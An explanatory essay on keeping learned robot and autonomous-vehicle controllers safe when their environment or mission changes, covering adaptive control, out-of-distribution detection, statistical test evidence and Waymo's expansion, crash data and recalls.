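A safety filter is meant to step in before the network's mistakes hurt anybody, so it doesn't need the network to drive well in the forest. But the proof that a filter works depends on assumptions. The supply robot's braking filter relies on a model of how the robot moves, on perception that supplies the distance to the nearest person, and on a definition of what counts as safe. A new context or mission can make any of these wrong, and some of the failures are much easier to notice than others.

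### A different surface

The motion model is the easiest to check, because the robot can compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the filter's model predicts that full braking will slow the robot at 4 m/s² and the motion sensors record only 1.5 m/s², software can detect the error within a fraction of a second. But the error only shows up when the robot brakes hard, and by then the robot is too close to the person to stop in time.

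The robot could test the grip by tapping its brakes whenever the ground changes, but a tap that slows it at 1 m/s² shows only that the ground can support braking at that rate. To find out whether the ground can support 4 m/s², the robot has to brake much harder. If the filter relies only on grip that the robot has just demonstrated, then after a 1 m/s² tap, a robot moving at 5 m/s must keep 12.5 m clear.

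Control engineers have a better answer, which is a controller that keeps correcting its own model. DARPA funded this kind of work in a programme called Learning Introspective Control, meant for systems that must respond to changes nobody predicted at design time. *MAGIC-VFM* (2024) gives one team's results from the programme's tests at Sandia National Laboratories in 2023, in which a person drove a tracked robot about 40 cm wide with a joystick. The team's controller starts from a model of how the robot's velocity $x$ changes in response to a command $u$:

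$$\dot{x} = A x + (B + \Delta)\,u$$

Engineers estimate $A$ and $B$ beforehand. $\Delta$ is a correction that the controller updates as the robot drives. In these tests it was just four numbers. When the organisers weakened one track without signalling the change to the controller, the robot's motion differed from the model's prediction, and the controller adjusted $\Delta$ to compensate.

The robot drove through a chicane, up a slippery ramp with patches of carpet, along a narrowing corridor and over a series of wedges. Across the four exercises, the system cut forward-speed error by 33% to 64% and turning-speed error by 19% to 46%. In the chicane, the driver could hardly feel the weakened track after a short adjustment.

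These figures probably overstate how well the controller works. The team measured error against the driver's joystick command when the system was off, but against speeds from a planner that already allowed for the weakened track when the system was on. The planner also slowed the robot by a factor of about 2.5 in the chicane, and the four exercises together took 147 seconds instead of 89. Slowing down when grip is poor is sensible, but it makes any controller look more accurate.

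A correction also takes time to learn. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes flight tests in which engineers used an aircraft's flaps to make it less stable in roll in mid-flight. The adaptive system made large errors at first, then learned the new dynamics and navigated as expected. A robot 3 m from a walker doesn't have the room for a few oscillations that an aircraft at altitude has. The mathematical guarantee in *MAGIC-VFM* has the same limitation, because it ensures that errors shrink quickly to within a bound but allows them to start outside it.

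A camera can shorten the delay. In another version of the controller, a network uses camera images of the ground beside the tracks to adjust the correction as the surface changes. The team trained it on 20 minutes of driving over two slopes at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where it cut the average position error to 6 cm, from 13 cm with adaptation alone. In simulations of surfaces that look alike but behave differently, as deep and shallow sand do, the controller had to rely more on online correction, but its total error stayed below that of the controller without a camera.

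For the supply robot, this suggests starting with a cautious estimate of its braking ability in the forest and raising it as the robot gathers evidence of grip. The robot would set off slowly, but the filter's guarantee wouldn't depend on how fast the robot learns.

### A person the robot doesn't detect

Weak brakes produce a measurable error as soon as the robot uses them, but when the perception system misses a person, the readings all agree until the collision. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026), a research agenda by 14 specialists in testing and verification, describes the same problem in systems that convert camera images into an explicit list of objects. If the list omits a pedestrian, all the later reasoning can be formally correct but based on a false description of the scene.

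A second sensor helps if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose the camera and the laser scanner each miss one person in 100 on roads, independently. Together they miss one in 10,000. In the forest, bushes may hide one person in five from both sensors, so the pair misses at least one in five. The calculation was correct for the road, but it assumed independent failures, and that assumption is false in the forest even though neither sensor has changed.

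Zheng and colleagues want perception components to output each label with its uncertainty and the conditions under which it holds, and to be able to output "unknown". The robot could then slow down when it can't see into a thicket. This depends on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means detecting during operation that an input is unlike the training data.

### Scoring how unfamiliar a picture is

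An OOD detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the network's own confidence. If the network gives its likeliest answer a probability of only 40%, the picture may be unfamiliar. But networks are often confident about pictures unlike anything in their training, so many detectors measure distance instead:

$$s(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

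Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for picture $x$, $\mu$ is the average of those lists over the training pictures, and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in the lists vary together. The detector raises an alarm if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The choice of threshold trades false alarms against misses. Suppose engineers rescale a score so that ordinary road pictures average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Pictures of people half hidden by leaves average 2, and pictures taken through a muddy lens average 5, with the same spread. If the scores follow bell curves, the rates are:

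| Threshold | False alarms on ordinary road pictures | Half-hidden people missed | Muddy lens missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 0.04% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% | 2.8% |

At ten pictures a second, the middle threshold produces a false alarm about every ten seconds on a familiar road, and still misses most of the half-hidden people. Requiring five alarms in a row before the robot reacts would remove most isolated false alarms, but a robot moving at 5 m/s would then travel 2.5 m before reacting to a real one.

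Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed this field for safety engineers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They report that detectors generally do much worse on inputs that look like the training data but mean something different, which matches the gap in the table between the muddy lens and the half-hidden person. They argue that in safety-critical work, keeping misses low matters more than a good overall score, though too many false alarms slow a system and lead its operators to distrust it.

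They also warn against treating "unfamiliar" as "unsafe". In one of their examples, a ground robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings may set off an alarm, although ceiling colour has no bearing on collisions. The supply robot could likewise halt all day because the leaves had changed colour. Treating "familiar" as "safe" is more dangerous. The driving models that barely responded to pedestrians failed in scenes much like their training data, so a detector of unfamiliar scenes would probably have raised no alarm.

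The threshold can also go out of date. Engineers choose it from test results, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a shift in the data may invalidate this calibration even if the system hasn't become unsafe. If autumn light raises every score by 1, false alarms at the middle threshold rise from 1% to 9%, or nearly one a second. An operator frustrated by the alarms might then raise the threshold, and the monitor would miss more cases of people hidden behind leaves.

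### What theory allows a detector to promise

More data won't always fix this. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending a conference paper of 2022, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. In operation, a fraction $\pi$ of inputs comes from some unfamiliar distribution and the rest from the familiar one, and the algorithm knows neither $\pi$ nor the unfamiliar distribution. Detection is learnable if, for every mixture under consideration, the error $R$ of the detector that algorithm $A$ builds from $n$ familiar examples $S_n$ approaches the smallest error possible for that type of detector:

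$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S_n))\big] - \min_h R(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0 \text{ as } n \to \infty$$

Fang and colleagues proved that no method can always learn, from familiar inputs alone, how best to flag unfamiliar ones. One reason is that the two kinds of input can overlap. Suppose a robot's detector is trained on road pictures, and a dim shape behind a trunk appears in 1% of road pictures and 30% of forest pictures. If the robot spends one hour in 100 in the forest, most pictures with that shape come from the road, and the detector makes fewer errors by accepting them. If it spends half its time there, nearly all of them come from the forest, and the detector should flag them. The detector can't learn from road pictures how much time the robot will spend in the forest.

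Removing the overlap doesn't always help. For ordinary fully connected networks and distributions that never overlap, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, an algorithm given enough examples will have processed every familiar input and can flag everything else. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions. In practice, detection is learnable when unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

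Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such impossibility results too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They relax the requirement that the same number of examples be enough for every problem in a class. If the number can vary by problem, OOD detection becomes learnable in several of the cases previously ruled out. This is a fair correction to the theory, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has a million road images and needs to know whether they are enough for a particular forest.

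### What detection adds to a safety argument

Hodge and colleagues see uses for OOD detection both before and during operation. At the start of a project, engineers can turn it into a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking vaguely for a "robust" detector. They can then run detectors on a dataset to find conditions in the ODD that the data hardly covers, and later on the trained network to find regions where it is weak. In operation, an alarm can start a fallback or call a person, and developers can respond to a slow drift in the scores by revising the ODD, retraining the network and updating the safety case.

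These uses support a claim that the system mostly works in conditions its developers examined, but they don't establish that it is safe there or unsafe elsewhere. Performance data are also scarce. Hodge and colleagues survey dozens of techniques but give no detection rates for a driving or flying task, and they found only limited work on verifying detectors for safety-critical use. Few of the papers they read say how long a detector takes to run, and fewer still give the worst-case time, which developers need to know for a robot moving at 5 m/s. In one encouraging result from the review, a general vision-language model identified closely similar but unfamiliar images with over 90% accuracy, but the researchers had to supply the names of the unfamiliar categories, so someone had to foresee them.

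A different kind of monitor tracks operating conditions instead of checking the image. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed one for a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as hitting a hidden pedestrian, and trace its possible causes back to conditions the car can measure, including light, fog, rain and speed. A probabilistic model then uses these measurements to update the car's estimate of how reliable its object detector is.

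This lets engineers read the reason for an alarm, for example "fog below 60 m visibility". But it only covers conditions that someone listed, so it would detect nightfall but not a missing kerb. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine the limits automatically from simulated drives, but people need to check the output. Two rules in their published example contradict each other, so a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather can be both inside and outside the domain.

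### A mission that changes what is safe

Mud and undergrowth don't change what the safety constraint should be, but a new mission can. Suppose the track has grown over and the owners want the robot to push through the brush. The braking filter stops the robot before it touches anything solid, so the robot halts just short of the first branch. The filter's motion model and distance measurement are both accurate, but the engineers wrote its constraint for a road, where any contact was an accident.

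Changing the filter to allow contact with branches takes only a few lines of code, but the robot's safety then depends on a network identifying branches correctly. On the road, a wrong label did little harm because the robot stopped for people, posts and bushes alike. In the forest, the robot could injure someone if the network mistakes an arm for a branch.

A different problem arises when the robot must work close to people. To hand a walker a water bottle, it must come within about half a metre. The perception contract allows a position error of half a metre, so at that distance the filter can't rule out that the robot is already touching the person, and the only safe speed is zero. Even at 1 m, with a 0.2-second delay and wet ground, the highest safe speed is just under 1 m/s. The new mission therefore needs a better sensor as well as a new rule.

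In both cases the robot stops, so someone will notice the problem. If the owners ask it to carry an injured walker, the problem may stay hidden until the first emergency. The backup controller then brakes as hard as it can, which was harmless when the robot carried boxes but could hurt a passenger. Every measurement stays within its expected range, because the error is in the engineers' original definition of "safe".

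An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector isn't much help when the mission changes. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot and a delivery robot that do different jobs in the same hospital. A robot that switches from one job to the other may record somewhat different images, and a detector might react to those, but it couldn't determine that a delivery robot may pass a bed that a cleaning robot has to approach. Zheng and colleagues observe that an instruction to keep a safe distance has no precise meaning until someone states the context, the mode of operation and the uncertainty. People have to decide again what they will not accept when the mission changes, whereas a change of surface mostly requires new measurements.

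### A backup that gets in the way

A safety filter can also keep everyone safe but prevent the system from completing its mission. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a backup controller built at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The backup controller has a proof that it avoids collisions, and it takes over from the main controller at the last safe moment. After building it, the team recognised that in some situations the two controllers could interfere with each other and block progress towards the goal.

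For example, when the supply robot reaches the edge of the brush, the network drives it forward and the backup stops it. Once the robot stops, the monitor classifies it as safe and returns control to the network, which drives forward again. Both controllers work as intended, but the robot stays where it is until its battery runs out. A new context makes this more likely because the network's behavior conflicts with the backup's limits in more situations. Engineers may then be tempted to loosen those limits.

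The laboratory responded with the Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning project, which tried to prove that the learned controller was safe by itself. The team translated small ReLU networks into formulas for an SMT solver. This program can serve as a verifier because it either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The team also found a way to use the solver to adjust a network's weights until chosen inputs give the required outputs. At the end of the project, the team reduced the range of inputs it had to check and then verified a network that had learned to avoid other aircraft.

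With such a proof, the controller may no longer need a backup that interrupts it. But Kouskoulas and colleagues say guarantees over continuous inputs are in general too difficult, and their networks were small. They also give no figures comparing how well the verified network and the older arrangement completed their missions. Engineers would have to repeat the proof whenever the definition of safe changed. For the brush, an easier remedy is to train the network with the filter in place, so it learns routes on which the filter rarely intervenes.

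### Re-checking only the affected parts

People who favour building safety into the structure can accept all these failures and still argue that structure limits the repair work, because engineers only have to recheck the contracts that a change affects. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers needn't verify the whole system again if a new component demonstrably meets the same contract as the old one and passes on information with the same meaning. But if the boundary between components has moved, so that they exchange a different kind of information, several claims further down the chain may fail together.

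Mud falls under the first condition. It changes the braking figure in the filter's contract, but engineers can compensate by lowering the speed cap, without revising the rest of the design. A person detector retrained on forest images can also qualify, if tests among trees show it still meets the perception contract. Those tests may be expensive, but they cover only one component.

The brush falls under the second. Perception used to supply only distances, and now it must also reliably distinguish branches from people. The filter uses that distinction to decide when to brake, the planner uses it to choose a route, and the monitor has to check whether it is reliable. The engineers must therefore re-examine all of these components, along with the definition of safe contact. This work is easy to underestimate because most of the code may be unchanged.

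Zheng and colleagues present this as a research programme. They say engineers still need stronger theories for re-checking one module when perception is only probably right, and they call for demonstrations in realistic systems that assurance still holds when components are replaced and data shifts. A contract also covers only the requirements someone wrote into it. Suppose the old detector often mistook dogs for people, so the robot stopped for them. The retrained detector no longer makes that mistake. It meets its contract and passes the local check, but the robot no longer stops for dogs and hits one.

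## How much of the old safety evidence still counts after a change?

Nobody wrote a requirement about dogs, so engineers would discover that fault only by driving the robot. Evidence from use reveals problems that nobody thought to specify, and engineers want it most after a change. But it takes a long time to collect, and every change gives them reason to doubt the evidence they already have.

### Three divided by the failure rate

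Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. A trial might be a mile of driving or an encounter with a walker. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, engineers need a clean run so long that a system failing at rate $p$ would manage it at most 5% of the time:

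$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. The runway detector's 30,000 approaches come from this rule. If the supply robot's owners set the same limit, so that it may come too close to a walker in at most one in 10,000 encounters, they also need 30,000 encounters without a failure, which takes 600 days at 50 encounters a day. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 encounters in total.

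Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

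Fleets are much larger now. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so they could cover the distance in about 16 months. But the software changes sooner than that. Waymo put out one release on 20 August 2025 and another on 5 November, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, by the estimate in NHTSA's *Investigation*, the notice that opened a probe of the company that autumn, so it drove about 22 million miles between the two releases. Even with no deaths in those miles, the $3/p$ rule would exclude only rates above about 14 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human figure.

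If every change resets the count of trials to zero, the safety evidence never accumulates. A predetermined change control plan doesn't avoid this, because it specifies in advance which tests a change must pass but doesn't reduce the number of trials those tests need.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list by a researcher who had worked on a reply to Kalra and Paddock, concedes that calculations based on mileage assume constant conditions, which rarely hold. The researcher still finds these calculations useful because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. The researcher adds that mileage is never the only evidence, since nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in it before it is driven.

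### Carrying evidence from winter to summer

Bayesian statistics can combine that earlier confidence with the driving record. Engineers start with a prior, which is a set of beliefs about how likely each failure rate is, and update it after every trial. But the answer depends on the prior, and few engineers can defend an exact one.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use a cautious version of this method. They complain that engineers often either reuse all their old evidence after a change or throw all of it away. In their example, a car with unchanged software has driven in a city through the winter and now faces the summer. They assume only three things:

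- With 80% confidence, the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- With 80% confidence, it fails in at most one in 10,000 summer scenarios.
- With 90% confidence, its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

They want to claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. A great many priors fit the three assumptions. In principle, the method works out the confidence that each of them would give after the trials, and reports the lowest:

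$$C = \inf_{F}\; \Pr\big(X_B \le 0.001 \;\big|\; n_A + n_B \text{ trials, no failures}\big)$$

Here $X_B$ is the unknown failure rate in summer, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of winter and summer trials, and $F$ ranges over every prior that fits. With 200 clean summer trials and no winter ones, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter trials raises it to about 0.899. They estimate that the 1,000 winter trials are equivalent to about 120 summer trials.

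The benefit levels off as winter trials accumulate. A simple prior that fits the assumptions and has three possibilities shows why. Each possibility is weighted by its prior probability times the chance that such a car would get through the trials without a failure.

| Possibility | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Prior belief | Weight after 200 summer trials | Weight after 1,000 winter trials as well |
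|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.784 | 0.710 |
| Dangerous in both | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Dangerous only in summer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.082 | 0.074 |

(To fit the assumptions exactly, the dangerous rates must be a hair above one in 1,000, and the winter rate in the last row a hair above one in 10,000.)

The confidence is the top row's share of the total weight. It is 0.827 after the summer trials and 0.872 once the winter trials are included. A car that is dangerous in both seasons would probably have failed at least once in 1,000 winter trials, so the clean record is strong evidence against that possibility. But a car that is dangerous only in summer is about as likely to pass the winter trials as a safe one. Adding more winter trials therefore doesn't change the ratio of the top row to the bottom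 row, and the confidence can't rise above about 0.905.

These figures are lower than the published 0.844 and 0.899. The worst case is the lowest confidence over all the priors, so it can't exceed the confidence that any one prior gives. The published figures therefore can't be exact worst cases and are better read as an illustration of the method.

The ceiling depends on how sure the engineers are that the new context is no worse. If they were 99% sure instead of 90%, the ceiling for this kind of prior would rise to about 0.99. If they were only 80% sure, all the probability they assign to a dangerous summer could be in the bottom row, and the winter trials wouldn't help at all. A good argument about the new context can therefore increase confidence more than thousands of additional trials in the old one.

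Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support their 90% by comparing the share of scenarios that are adverse, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. No formula leads from those two percentages to 90%, so it is a judgement. It also depends on which scenarios are listed as adverse. If low summer sun blinds the camera but isn't on the list, summer may look easier than it is.

The method does not cover changes to the system, such as new software, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave for future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a new version of a vehicle, including one with new software, or to the same vehicle in a new environment. It also gives a separate method for records that contain a few failures, whereas the winter example allows for none.

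For the supply robot, the bigger obstacle is the assumption that the new context is no worse. Its engineers might defend that assumption for a move from a busy road to a quiet one, but not for a move to a forest, where bushes hide people and the ground is slippery. In the worst case, their road trials would provide no evidence that the robot is safe there. A new mission is harder still because it changes what counts as a failure. For example, if the robot's new job is to walk behind a group, a thousand successful deliveries would not have tested how it responds when the group stops without warning.

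### How Waymo enters a new city

Waymo changes its cities, software and vehicles at the same time, and its published methods amount to a practical answer to the same problem. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes entering a new place in stages. People drive the cars first. Then the system drives with a trained operator on board who can take over, and the operator leaves only when Waymo judges the car ready. Waymo also takes cars on "road trips" to regions with different conditions and driving habits (Waymo, 2023).

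Staged entry has a statistical counterpart called confidence bootstrapping, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) attributes to Bishop and colleagues. A company can't show at the start that its cars will go 275 million miles without a death, but it may have good grounds to expect that ten cars will go a month without one. If they do, it has grounds to run a slightly larger fleet or a longer period. This limits the harm while there is little evidence.

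Waymo tests its cars for a new area even when the cars haven't changed. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) covers the start of driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The cars used the same hardware and software configurations as in the Phoenix suburbs, but Waymo still worked through collision scenarios for the new areas. It compares its cars' collision avoidance with that of an unimpaired human who is watching the hazard, a stricter standard than the average driver.

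In late 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) described driverless entry into new cities as routine and announced five more: Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. In each city, the company compares the cars' driving with a proven baseline, looks for local differences, adjusts the software where necessary and validates the result. It says it finds fewer local differences with every city, but the announcement gives no results for any particular city or release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists the occasions for a full readiness review, including a new area, a new vehicle and any software update relevant to safety. Twelve acceptance criteria guide the decision, and a steering committee and a safety board oversee it.

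### The crash record, city by city

The outcome is easier to check. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It also reports that, overall, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo counts every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. It also breaks these figures down by city. The last two columns of the table are its published rates multiplied by its mileage.

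| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, humans | Serious crashes, Waymo | Serious crashes expected of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1 | 9 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 2 | 32 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 1.9 |

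The injury figures are strong evidence that the system has worked in five different places. Serious crashes are too rare to show much in Atlanta, where average drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a smaller advantage. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for humans, but the sample was small. These figures don't contradict Waymo's, because the study covers earlier years than most of Waymo's mileage and includes crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction,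 almost the same as Waymo's.

Waymo's comparison has gaps that matter after a change. It leaves out freeways, where the company still has few miles. The published mileage comes from only five cities, so newer ones such as San Antonio and Miami don't appear, and none of the five gets much snow. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison, even though its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. It also pools data from all its software releases, which is reasonable because smaller groups would give less certain results.

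### What the recalls were about

Waymo filed several safety recalls over this period, most of which it carried out by updating software. They involve different kinds of change.

Some faults appear even when the mission and context haven't changed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between Waymo cars and gates, chains and similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had already identified the weakness and was working on it when the regulator began asking questions. The objects were rare enough for the problem to last two years in cities where the cars already operated.

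Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 followed a software change. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped correctly but sometimes moved off again too early. The software had long included a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how it predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

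A check of the changed component alone could easily have missed this. The new predictor may have been better on average, and the old feature hadn't changed, but the combination led the cars to break a traffic law they had followed more reliably before. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and the company began installing a fix on 5 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

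Waymo's repair may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was finished, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The Austin school district recorded 19 cases, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

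The flood recall arose from a change of place. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road during extreme weather. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* identifies the city as San Antonio, one of five that Waymo had announced the previous November. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. The car perceived the water well enough but took the wrong action, much like the driving models that failed when a scene demanded an unfamiliar response. Waymo had no software fix ready, so it applied the bounded-domain approach after the incident, using weather controls and map changes that same day to narrow the conditions in which its cars may drive.

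The freeway recall involved a new type of road in familiar cities. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, the city where Waymo has driven the most miles. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

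In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways over construction-zone incidents, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two further recalls the same month. One concerns closed lanes and still had no remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

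### The next city and the next release

Five cities are a small sample. Suppose each city is one trial, which the system passes if it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo has then passed all five. By the same reasoning as the $3/p$ rule, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 45% of cities, because $0.55^5$ is about 0.05. Even that bound assumes the cities were chosen at random, which they were not.

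That calculation is too harsh because it leaves out how similar Waymo's results are across cities. Human drivers' injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's highest city rate is only about 1.7 times its lowest. This consistency is a good reason to expect Waymo to have well under 1.5 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets in another warm American city, after the same preparation.

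It is a much weaker reason when one of those conditions is missing. Waymo plans to operate in Denver, and Quartz (2026) reports that it has prepared for snow with winter driving in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. That preparation may work well, but the 271 million miles contain almost no evidence of how Waymo's cars perform in snow. Waymo can't assume they will be at least as safe in Denver in January as in Phoenix, so it needs new trials in snow.

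For the next software release, Waymo's pooled crash record is mainly evidence about the company's process. Waymo has repeatedly changed its software and kept its crash rate low, so its reviews probably stop most releases that would make crashes much more common. But the reviews don't catch every fault, since Waymo says it applies them to all safety-relevant updates and it still sent out the faulty August release.

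The crash rate could hardly have exposed that fault, because none of the known cases ended in a collision. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That could be true even while the cars were passing stopped buses. A release can be no worse on average and still be worse at one thing, so engineers have to argue that it is "no worse" separately for each safety constraint.

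The evidence also has to come from relevant trials. To show with 95% confidence that a new release illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with such buses without a violation, however many miles its cars drive in between. Some of these encounters could be simulated, if the simulated buses and children behave realistically. In its reply to the November inquiry, Waymo said it had received no citations around school buses since March 2026. The strength of this evidence depends on how many stopped buses its cars met in those months and how often someone was there to report a violation.
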